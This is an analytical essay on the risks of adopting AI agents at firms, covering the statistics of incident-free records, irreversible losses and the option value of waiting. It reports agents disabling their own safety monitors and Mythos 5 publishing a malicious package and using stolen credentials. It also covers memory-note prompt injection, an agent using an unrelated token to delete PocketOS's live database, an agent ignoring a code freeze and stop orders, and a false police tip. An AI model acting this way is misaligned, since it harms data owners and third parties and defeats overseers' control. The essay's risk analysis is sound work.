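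METR was somewhat reassured that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But OpenAI has disclosed that in October two of its agents disabled or weakened the systems meant to catch them misbehaving, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports. OpenAI still found both cases within weeks. A firm can make such interference harder by keeping its logs where the agent has no permission to change them.

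### Code that causes trouble later

When an agent writes code, the benefit usually comes before the harm. The new feature works on the day the programmer accepts it, but a hidden fault may do no damage for months, until some input triggers it or an attacker finds it.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. Adopters' output, measured in lines of code added, rose several-fold in the first month, but the increase had faded after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. Further analysis suggests that the extra warnings and complexity were a major reason for the later slowdown.

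A team can easily report such a change as a success. Suppose the team saves 40 hours in the first two months, and the more complicated code then adds five hours of work a month. After eight more months the saving is gone, but the team may have bought more subscriptions long before that.

The study covers older tools. Complicated code is not necessarily insecure, but it gives reviewers more places to miss a flaw. The 2026 study of the company that set out to double its output found no rise in reversed changes, but its checks would miss faults that take months to appear. Both results could be true, because the company's programmers were paid staff with a review process, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

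In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested security more directly, using 200 programming tasks from real projects in which a human programmer had once introduced a security flaw. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. A tester who checked only whether the code worked would have accepted about five insecure solutions for every secure one. Current agents should do better on ordinary tasks, since the model dates from May 2025 and the test used only tasks where people had already made security mistakes.

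Models such as GPT-6 Astra are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so attackers may take much less time to exploit a flaw that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A firm can run the same kind of model on its own code first, but this helps only if someone has time to fix what the model finds, and reviewers were already the bottleneck at many firms.

### Add-ons and stored instructions

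An add-on is outside software that gives an agent a new ability, such as connecting to a calendar. It can be harmless when a firm checks it and become dangerous later, for instance if someone hijacks the supplier's account and sends out a malicious update. The agent then starts doing harm even though the firm has changed nothing.

Malicious instructions can also take effect long after they arrive. Some agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. If an instruction from a hostile email gets into those notes, the agent may act on it weeks later, during an unrelated job. A filter that checks only that day's incoming text would find nothing wrong, and an investigator who read only that day's emails would not find the cause.

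In one of Anthropic's three incidents, trust in outside software quickly spread an attack. During a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's new employees to install a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Help Net Security reports that the package stayed there for about an hour and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new packages to inspect them. The package sent out the company's credentials, which deleting the package would not cancel, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems.

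A firm can reduce this risk by keeping each add-on at a fixed version, checking updates before installing them, recording where each stored note came from and letting old notes expire. These measures have drawbacks, because an agent with no memory is less convenient and a firm that delays every update also delays the ones that fix security flaws.

### Normalisation of deviance

In each of these cases the technology hides the loss, but people can also stop looking for it. In normalisation of deviance, people gradually come to accept breaking a safety rule because doing so has not yet caused harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

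Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. From 1981, engineers found damaged rings after some flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, so they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and let the flights continue. On an unusually cold morning in 1986, a joint failed. Vaughan concluded that the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. They had followed their procedures at each step but gradually accepted more damage as normal, and other organisations can drift into danger in the same way.

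The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in an essay that Willison quotes. He argues that companies increasingly let untrusted model output trigger consequential actions, and that they relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He writes that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

The figures on approval prompts and code review fit this account. Experienced users of Claude Code let it approve its own actions more often than new users did, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and the company with the doubling target had people review a shrinking share of its code. Relaxing a control can still be reasonable, as when a manager stops checking every letter a new clerk writes after six good months. It depends on whether the good months tested the danger that the control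 guards against. If the invoice agent has typed 5,000 amounts correctly, the company has good reason to check fewer amounts, but no new reason to trust the agent with an invoice sent by a thief.

NASA had evidence of near misses as well as safe landings, because some rings had come back damaged. Firms that use agents can also count near misses, such as actions a classifier blocked, permissions far broader than a job needed, or false bank details a clerk happened to notice. A rising count is a warning even if the firm has not lost anything.

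### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of causing an incident each time it does a job, independently of its other jobs. The chance that it does n jobs without incident is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p. The answer is close to

p = 3/n.

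After 10,000 runs without incident, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the incident rate is about 3 in 10,000 per run. At a large company whose agents do 5,000 runs a day, that rate would mean 1.5 incidents a day.

| Runs without incident | Time at 5,000 runs a day | Upper bound per run | Incidents still possible at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 days | 3 in 10,000 | 1.5 a day |
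| 100,000 | 20 days | 3 in 100,000 | About 1 a week |
| 1,825,000 | 1 year | 1.6 in a million | 3 a year |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But at the usual level of confidence, a period without incidents doesn't rule out three incidents in the next equally long period. The same formula applied to the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster gives an upper bound of about 12% per flight.

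Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A firm with that rate would have about a 65% chance of completing 10,000 runs without incident. If it then did 5,000 runs a day, it would have an incident about every five days. The rate itself doesn't apply to office work, because the runs were hacking exercises and four of the six affected the same organisation.

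The formula also assumes that the firm notices every incident immediately. If it notices only one in ten, the upper bound is ten times as high, and 10,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with 15 incidents a day. If incidents take three months to notice, a firm that has used an agent for six months has a meaningful record of only the first three months.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of security when attackers choose when to attack. The chance of a successful attack on any run is the chance that someone attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack works. A clean record limits only this product, and attackers control the first factor. Suppose an agent obeys half of all planted instructions, but nobody has sent it any. It will complete 10,000 runs without incident and may then fail on the first day someone attacks it. Even if ten of those runs had contained attacks and every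 attack had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on an attack's chance of success would be about 26%.

The thief also has reasons to wait. He can test his wording on his own copy of the agent, where the intended victim cannot see it. As the agent's good record grows, the company may raise the agent's payment limit and let the clerk check less, so the thief can steal more later with less chance of discovery.

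### Years of use without disaster

People who favour adoption can fairly object that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever trust anything. Long use without disaster does count as evidence. By the formula, after a year without disaster at 5,000 runs a day, the upper bound on the chance of disaster per run is more than 180 times lower than after the first two days. A long record is probably the best evidence a firm can have about accidents in routine work, where no attacker chooses when a failure happens and mistakes quickly come to light.

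The lack of a major known attack is also some evidence that attacks are difficult or unprofitable, and it should have made people somewhat less afraid. Thieves would like to rob companies that use agents, and if that were easy and profitable, one would expect many victims by now. Yet even Willison, who had warned about prompt injection for years, had seen no headline-grabbing case of real economic harm by December 2025, and he worried that nobody would care about the problem without one.

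How much a clean record shows depends on whether victims knew about break-ins and reported them, and the break-ins at real organisations show that victims often do not know. The evidence also becomes outdated when the agent changes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a firm that always used the newest model had about two months of experience with Opus 5 before replacing it. Some of that experience carries over, but a new model may fail in new ways. An agent given a new permission has no record of using it, so two years of reading invoices without an incident are almost no evidence of what would happen if the agent could also release payments.

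A firm can test whether it would notice losses before any real ones occur. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs and still caught none of its agents' break-ins, and that monitoring should be judged by whether it would catch such things. The invoice company could test its own monitoring by planting twenty false changes of bank details over a few months, secretly blocking the payments, and counting how many changes its staff report. If they report only five, the company should assume that it has missed most of what has gone wrong, despite its clean record.

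## Losses that cannot be undone

A clerk who discovers in June that the invoice company has been paying a thief since March still has to get the money back, and by then the thief has probably moved it. An irreversible loss is a loss that no later spending can fully undo. Many losses fall short of that, and they differ in what repair takes:

- restored at once, as when a clerk retrieves a deleted invoice from the recycle bin;
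- restored at a price, as when staff retype a month of records from paper;
- never restored, as when the only copy of a file is gone or a secret is out.

If an agent deletes a company's invoice records, the damage depends on which copies survive. With a copy from the previous night, the clerks retype at most one day's invoices, about 50, which takes five hours at six minutes each. If the latest copy is three months old, they retype 3,000, which takes 300 hours. If the agent has also deleted the emails that the invoices came in, the company has to ask its suppliers to send them again and may never get them all.

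A backup undoes a deletion because a copy of a file is as good as the original. It does nothing about disclosure, because the harm comes from a copy that somebody else holds and nobody can recall. Each backup is also one more copy that a thief might steal. The company can sometimes make leaked information worthless, as when it changes a leaked password, which takes a minute. Other information loses value over time, and leaked prices matter less once the contracts expire. But a leaked medical record can stay sensitive for good, because the patient cannot change the diagnosis.

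### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database. To do this it needed a key to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that key, an API token, to add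 and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's regular backups inside it, so they were deleted too. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it after the event.

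The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping these companies, his customers, rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

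Railway recovered all the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. By then it was Sunday, and the database had been gone for about two days. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on screen. The data loss had seemed permanent on Friday, but only the disruption to the rental companies on Saturday could not be undone.

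### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both his suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised protection against destructive commands, and his project's rules forbade them, but neither stopped the agent. He thought Railway's failings were arguably worse, because it let one command delete a live database, kept the backups in the same place and issued tokens with unlimited power. He said little about his own part except that he had not known what the token could do.

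Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a fully permissioned token and used an old entry point to Railway's system. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that Railway's process made the broadest tokens the easiest to create. He also wrote that Railway offered narrower tokens, which contradicts Crane. The stored tokens he lists differ in which projects and environments they give access to, but he mentions no difference in what the holder may do there. If there is none, even the narrowest token that could change the live site's web address could also have deleted its database.

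Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, a company that sells access controls, called the case an access control failure in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*.

Each of these explanations identifies something that could have prevented the loss. The most informative may be the old entry point, because it shows the same action with and without a safeguard. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but no time to undo one made through the API, the interface that agents and other software use.

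Railway added the delay to the API within days. In terms of the earlier trade-off, it had slack, since the change prevents almost no useful work by its customers. A support thread from August, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), illustrates the inconvenience. A customer complained that they could not delete an unwanted volume, and an automatic reply explained that it would disappear after 48 hours and that nobody could shorten the wait.

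### Four other deletions

Other cases vary in how badly they ended and in how good the evidence is.

| Case | What disappeared | What made the outcome better or worse | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | Replit did not yet automatically separate test databases from live ones | One customer's posts, though the chief executive accepted the complaint |
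| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 files and the project's version history | No copy on another computer | One Reddit post, since deleted |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | The finished edit of a season | The backup failed, but the raw footage survived | Anonymous sources blame an agent, and the broadcaster denies it |
| Law professor, 2026 | A year of lecture notes and a current syllabus | Dropbox, an online storage service, had copies | His own account |

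Replit's AI agent builds software from written requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent wiped a live database while the investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the behaviour unacceptable and said the company had begun separating test databases from live ones automatically.

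In the Claude Code case, a developer had asked the agent to make repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the originals. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. The developer used Git, a program that records every version of a project, and it could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were on the same computer and were gone as well.

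The television case may not involve an agent at all. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server, where it erased a season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, first spoke of a technical failure and knew nothing of an AI. According to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's programme director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own, and that afternoon TV4 announced that its investigation blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. The loss itself is not in dispute. The season can be restored only because the raw footage survives. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that several hundred days of work are gone and that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

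William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he came back to a message saying Claude had accidentally deleted his files and had not restored them. He had copies in Dropbox, so the deletion was an annoyance rather than the loss of a year of notes.

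### Why the surroundings matter more than the agent

Baude and the developer with the 48,218 files both used Claude for routine file work, and both lost files they hadn't asked it to delete. One of them got his files back because he had copies elsewhere. The setup around the agent mattered even more at Railway, where the same command could be undone or not depending on where it came in.

This weakens any safeguard that evaluates the command. Claude Code's auto mode tries to block actions that look irreversible, but the text of a delete command does not show whether the host will keep the data for another 48 hours. In the PocketOS case, the founder did not know whether the host had kept the data, and for a time the host did not know either.

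On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with the username antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help after deleting the wrong volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread records no recovery, and Railway's forum closed it automatically after replies stopped. If the offsite backups covered that volume too, the customer may have given up on data that still existed. Crane's post, by contrast, had millions of views. Customers cannot plan around a backup that only the host can see and that the host restores at its discretion.

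Three arrangements would have turned most of these deletions into small losses. The first is a backup on a different system that someone has tested by restoring from it. Mastiff apparently learned that its backup did not work only when it needed it. The second is a delay before a deletion takes effect, which keeps the choice open until more is known. Unlike an approval prompt, a delay does not depend on a tired person reading carefully at the right moment. The third is a separate credential for the backups, stored where the agent cannot find it. PocketOS's agent went looking for a key outside its task, and an attacker controlling an agent would have every reason to look for the backups first.

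The agent still matters, because it determines how often a company has to restore anything. An agent with enough authority can destroy the safeguards along with the data, so backups matter more than the agent only while it cannot access them.

### Acts that no backup covers

Backups help much less once an agent's action reaches other people, as a sent message does. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not mention forms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The police learned of the tip when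 Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. A department spokesman said all were incomplete, so nobody processed them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal. But the harm stayed small in both cases because of how the recipients handled what they received, which the sender could not control. A tip with a name and a plausible story might have sent detectives after an innocent person. A company can hold its agent's outgoing mail for an hour, much as it can delay deletions, but once the mail is sent, it can only send a correction.

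Whether a mistaken payment can be reversed depends largely on the payment system. In February 2025, OpenAI's web agent Operator spent $31.43 on groceries for a newspaper columnist who had asked it only to find the cheapest eggs. A shop can refund that. A year later, a trading agent misread a request for a small transfer and sent a stranger everything it held, about $250,000 in digital tokens, which nobody could reverse. Both examples come from *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III*, a blog post by Cyera, which sells data security software. When a payment cannot be reversed, the closest substitute for a backup is a limit on the amount. The $500 limit described earlier would cap the loss from a single mistake by the invoice agent at $500.

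Some leaked secrets, such as passwords, can be replaced, while others, such as diagnoses, cannot. Another Cyera study mentions that Claude Code printed secret keys on a screen despite instructions not to. The owner could cancel those keys, but Sears cannot replace the customer histories in the 3.7 million records exposed through its AI chatbot.

Intrusions into other people's systems combine these problems. The three organisations that Claude broke into during security exercises can change their passwords and rebuild their machines, but they can't undo the fact that their data was read. Mint also describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to identify where a photograph was taken. The model found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's website and used them to fetch map data directly. As at PocketOS, someone had left a working key in a file, but this file belonged to a third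 party. Backups or delays on Anthropic's own systems would not have changed the outcome.

Safeguards around an agent can protect a company against deletion and partly against bad payments, where limits can cap the loss. For sent messages, leaked secrets and intrusions, the only full protection is to use an agent that lacks the permission or connection needed to cause them.

### People delete databases too

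Defenders of agents can point out that employees deleted things by mistake long before agents existed. The Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and did not mention an agent, and TV4 attributes the lost season to a person. Companies keep backups largely because people make mistakes. If an agent makes these mistakes no more often than people do, it seems unfair to hold it to a higher standard.

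Speed distinguishes agents from people less than it first appears. The Claude Code clean-up removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, of which it was supposed to delete roughly 7,300, but any programmer can write a script that works as fast. The command that destroyed PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and would have taken as long if a person had run it. The agent skipped the hesitation beforehand, when a person would have had to notice the problem, search for a key and wonder why a key for web addresses was about to delete a disk. Agents can also be hard to interrupt. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail account after a successful test on a small practice inbox. TechRadar reports that it deleted and archived hundreds of emails while she told it to stop.

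Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. He works for the company embarrassed by an agent's mistake, and the cases only partly support his claim. Claude told both Baude and the developer plainly what it did, which some employees would not have done.

A better reply is that agents can make mistakes on a larger scale. A person clearing out 614 folders by hand would probably notice the first few wrong deletions, but the agent acted on the same misunderstanding throughout. Every copy of the agent may also repeat the error, just as every copy may follow the same planted instructions.

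Comparing how often agents and people cause such losses would settle the question, but nobody has published comparable rates. The largest collection of cases is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for Cyera. They started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, confirmed 344 as relevant to businesses, and found 188 in which an AI system did damage without any attacker. They found only 27 such cases between January and November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December, when coding agents were spreading through companies.

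These numbers show that accidents of this kind happen regularly, but they are too rough to support many other conclusions. The text gives 65 deletions and the chart 69. The main categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases are counted twice. Halamish and Tokarev sorted the reports with Claude and then reviewed them by hand, and they acknowledge that dramatic incidents are more likely to become public. The collection covers much more than office agents, since it includes stalled robot taxis and the Sears records, which were in a publicly accessible database or interface. Without knowing how many jobs agents did, one can't tell whether cases rose because agents became more dangerous or because more of them were in use.

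Halamish and Tokarev also write that the damage is usually irreversible, but they do not report how many victims recovered their data. Their opening example is PocketOS, and they do not mention that Railway had restored everything a month earlier. Their advice to require explicit approval before any deletion is sounder than this claim. They think it would have prevented most of the deletions they found. Like other approval prompts, this would work best if the agent rarely had to ask about anything else.

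Kore.ai, which sells software for building and managing AI agents, surveyed more than 400 IT leaders whose organisations run agents. IT Brew reports that 93% said reversing agents' improper actions had cost significant money. This suggests that expensive reversals are common, but respondents decided for themselves what "significant" meant, and the figure does not compare agents' mistakes with those of employees. A high figure also helps Kore.ai sell its software.

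Even with good rates, whether the agent or the employee looks safer could depend on whether one counts accidents per unit of work or per day. Suppose an employee runs 100 commands a day and destroys something important once in 100,000 commands, or once in 1,000 working days. An agent that is twice as careful but runs 2,000 commands a day will do so once in 100 working days. If its commands are as useful as the employee's, the agent does half as much damage for the same amount of work, so the defenders are right that it is safer. But the company now has ten times as many accidents to recover from. If its backup fails one time in ten, it would permanently lose something important about every 1,000 working days instead of every 10,000.

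## Adopting now or waiting to learn

A company that could suffer an irreversible loss from deploying an agent has a reason to wait, even if it expects the agent to be beneficial on average. By waiting, it may learn whether the danger is real before it chooses whether to adopt. It no longer has that choice if it adopts first and suffers the loss. The value of keeping the choice open until more is known is called option value.

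### Land, factories and security budgets

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for decisions about land. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later. Development is irreversible, and the planner doesn't yet know how much the undeveloped land will turn out to be worth, but will learn more over time. Planners often decide by substituting an average for the unknown value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that this understates the case for waiting, because a planner who waits can choose again later with better information. They describe the correction as a shadow tax on developing now. The tax may be too small to change the decision, and Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible actions are always wrong.

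The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Agents meet the irreversibility condition in an unusual way. A company can reverse the deployment in an afternoon by cancelling the agent's subscription, but it cannot reverse a leak of contracts that happened the day before.

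Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to business investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out their basic case, a factory that makes one unit of a product each year forever. Suppose the factory costs $1,000, the product sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now is worth $100 net of costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $295 net of costs, because the company avoids owning a factory that loses money if the price falls.

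Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied the idea to computer security in 2003. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restates their example. A company can pay a consultant a nonrefundable $1 million for help against security breaches until the end of the year. The help will save either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and the company will know which after one month. On average, hiring the consultant immediately is worth $440,000, while waiting a month and hiring only if the savings are high is worth $600,000.

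In this example, the company is already exposed and postpones only its defence. It goes unprotected for a month and may suffer $200,000 in breaches that the consultant would have prevented. That delay is reasonable only because the losses are small and regular. If one unprotected month could cost $10 million, waiting would be a bad decision, so the example does not justify deploying an agent now and buying the controls later. The retailer Target shows how delaying defence can end. After criminals broke into its systems in 2013, it told investors that it would speed up a planned $100 million investment in chip-enabled payment cards.

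### Four plans for the same agent

Suppose an agent would bring a company $10,000 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw. If the company deploys a flawed agent, the flaw costs it $150,000 once, so the average loss from deploying is $15,000.

| Plan | Average gain | Average loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Wait one period while other companies' use reveals any flaw, then adopt if there is none | 9 | 0 | 9 |
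| Wait one period when only the company's own use could reveal a flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the agent at one-tenth scale, then adopt if no flaw appears | 1 + 9 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Adopting now is worth 5, which is better than never adopting, but waiting is worth 4 more if others will reveal the flaw. If nobody else will, a company that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. It would then weigh a gain of 10 against an average loss of 15, so it would never adopt. The trial recovers most of the value because the company learns from its own use while risking only a tenth of the loss.

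Fisher argues that Arrow and Fisher's option value and Dixit and Pindyck's are formally equivalent. In this example they lead to the same choice but have different values. Arrow and Fisher's is 9, the value of waiting with learning (9) minus the value of waiting without it (0). Dixit and Pindyck's is 4, the value of the best plan that uses the option to wait (9) minus the value of the best plan that ignores it (5). Fisher and Hanemann say that another economist, Freeman, similarly confused the value of the information with the net advantage of waiting. The useful number for a manager is 4, the most the company should pay for the chance to wait.

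The table depends on several assumptions:

- the company cares only about averages, and a loss of 150 would not ruin it;
- money in the second period is worth as much as money in the first;
- once the flaw has done its full damage, the company can go on using the agent;
- a trial at one-tenth scale risks one-tenth of the loss;
- a trial, or other companies' use, always reveals an existing flaw within one period;
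- nobody can repair the flaw.

If developers could repair the flaw during the first period, waiting would be worth 10 instead of 9. Most of the other assumptions favor caution, and the one about revealing the flaw matters most.

### When a trial reveals nothing

A trial can miss a flaw because it is too safe. Suppose the invoice company tests its agent on made-up invoices. The agent cannot leak a real contract or pay a real thief, but it also never has to handle the odd attachments and half-true claims that arrive in the real mailbox. A trial can also miss a flaw because too little money is at stake. An attacker who would spend a week on a company whose agent controls $1 million may ignore one whose agent controls $5,000.

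Let r be the chance that the one-tenth trial reveals a flaw that exists, and suppose that a flaw it misses does no harm until full deployment. A company that expands whenever the trial goes well can expect

12.5r − 4.

| Chance that the trial reveals an existing flaw | Value if the company expands after a quiet trial | Value if it stops after a quiet trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 72% | 5 | −0.1 |
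| 50% | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% | −4 | 1 |

A trial that would catch the flaw half the time is worth less than adopting immediately, because the company gives up most of the first period's gain and still runs much of the risk. If the trial cannot reveal anything and the company takes finding no problems as proof of safety, it expects to lose 4, because it runs the same risk as an immediate adopter but gains 11 instead of 20. As with the clean records discussed earlier, a trial that finds no problems is informative only if it tested for the danger in question.

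The company can raise r by attacking its own trial. Instead of waiting for a real thief, it can plant hostile invoices and false changes of bank details among the made-up mail, and it can use the same attacks as professional testers. These will not cover everything a determined attacker would try, but they are a much better test than three months without an incident.

Waiting for other companies to adopt first has the same weakness. If their use reveals an existing flaw with probability s, waiting is worth 14s − 5, or nothing when that is negative. Waiting beats immediate adoption only when s is above about 71%. The break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models went unnoticed for weeks or months, so s may be much lower than a company thinks if it waits for only one quarter and relies on the news.

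### Slow adoption or fast adoption

Two economic models of AI reach opposite advice because they treat this learning differently.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove harmful. If it does, each industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that chatbots harm learning. More capable technology also does more damage if it proves harmful. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come.

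An industry should switch once its yearly gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the later losses of an industry that is stuck).

μ is the current belief that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm appears if it exists, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The losses in brackets are the damage plus the output that the old technology would have produced, both discounted to today. As years pass without harm, μ falls and the gap between the technologies widens, so industries switch in order of risk, starting with the safest.

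Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of harm, a 50% chance of being stuck, damage of one to five times an industry's output, and an average of 20 years before harm appears. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and the model's formula implies that only about 3% of industries should have switched after the first 20. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress slows adoption because it also increases the possible damage, while a short delay gives up little compared with the very large future benefit. This holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces; when the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

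Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat these conclusions with caution, and the 40-year figure is no guide for one company choosing an invoice agent. The more useful finding is that when harm is irreversible and knowledge arrives over time, there is reason to start with the least dangerous uses.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, lets knowledge come from use. A planner chooses how much AI society adopts in the first of two periods, anywhere between none and all. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share adopted. Let b be the benefit of full adoption per period, d the damage per period if the AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight given to the second period. If society can stop using the AI once it discovers the harm, adopting fully at the start is worth

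b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

With b = 10, d = 150, μ = 10% and δ = 1, adopting loses 5 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether the agent causes harm, so the second period brings 10 with a 90% chance, and the expected total is 4. A planner who expected to learn nothing would never adopt, but one who learns through use should adopt at once if the chance of harm is below 12.5%. The manuscript prints this cut-off with a sign reversed, which would give 14.3%. The total is 4 instead of the 5 in the earlier table because damage recurs in Gans's model, so a planner who finds harm gives up the second period's benefit.

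If society cannot stop, the same numbers give the opposite advice. A harmful AI would then do damage in both periods, full adoption would be worth −10, and the planner should stay out. Gans compares the cases with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| How people learn of harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if adoption looked worthwhile anyway, and sometimes faster if it did not |
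| Without use, as in a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if adoption looked worthwhile anyway, otherwise no change |

The two models differ on whether harms come to light faster when more people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they do not. They call this a simplification, justify it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and leave learning through early adoption to later research. Gans assumes that nobody learns anything without use. Neither assumption contradicts the other model's logic, and both models favour caution when adoption looks worthwhile but is irreversible.

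Economists had the same disagreement decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives without development, from dependent learning, where only development produces it. For example, finding out whether there is oil under the sea off California requires drilling, but studying a forest is a better way to find out whether it contains medicinal plants than logging it. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for the environment, but that which kind applies is a question of fact to settle case by case.

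The value of a trial also depends on how much development it takes to learn. The earlier table assumes that a one-tenth trial reveals any flaw, which makes the trial worth 8.5. In Gans's model, a one-tenth trial reveals a flaw only one time in ten. If the trial revealed none, the chance of harm would still be about 9%, too high to go ahead. With the same payoffs and initial chance of harm as in the table, the planner would therefore lose 0.5 on average by running the trial.

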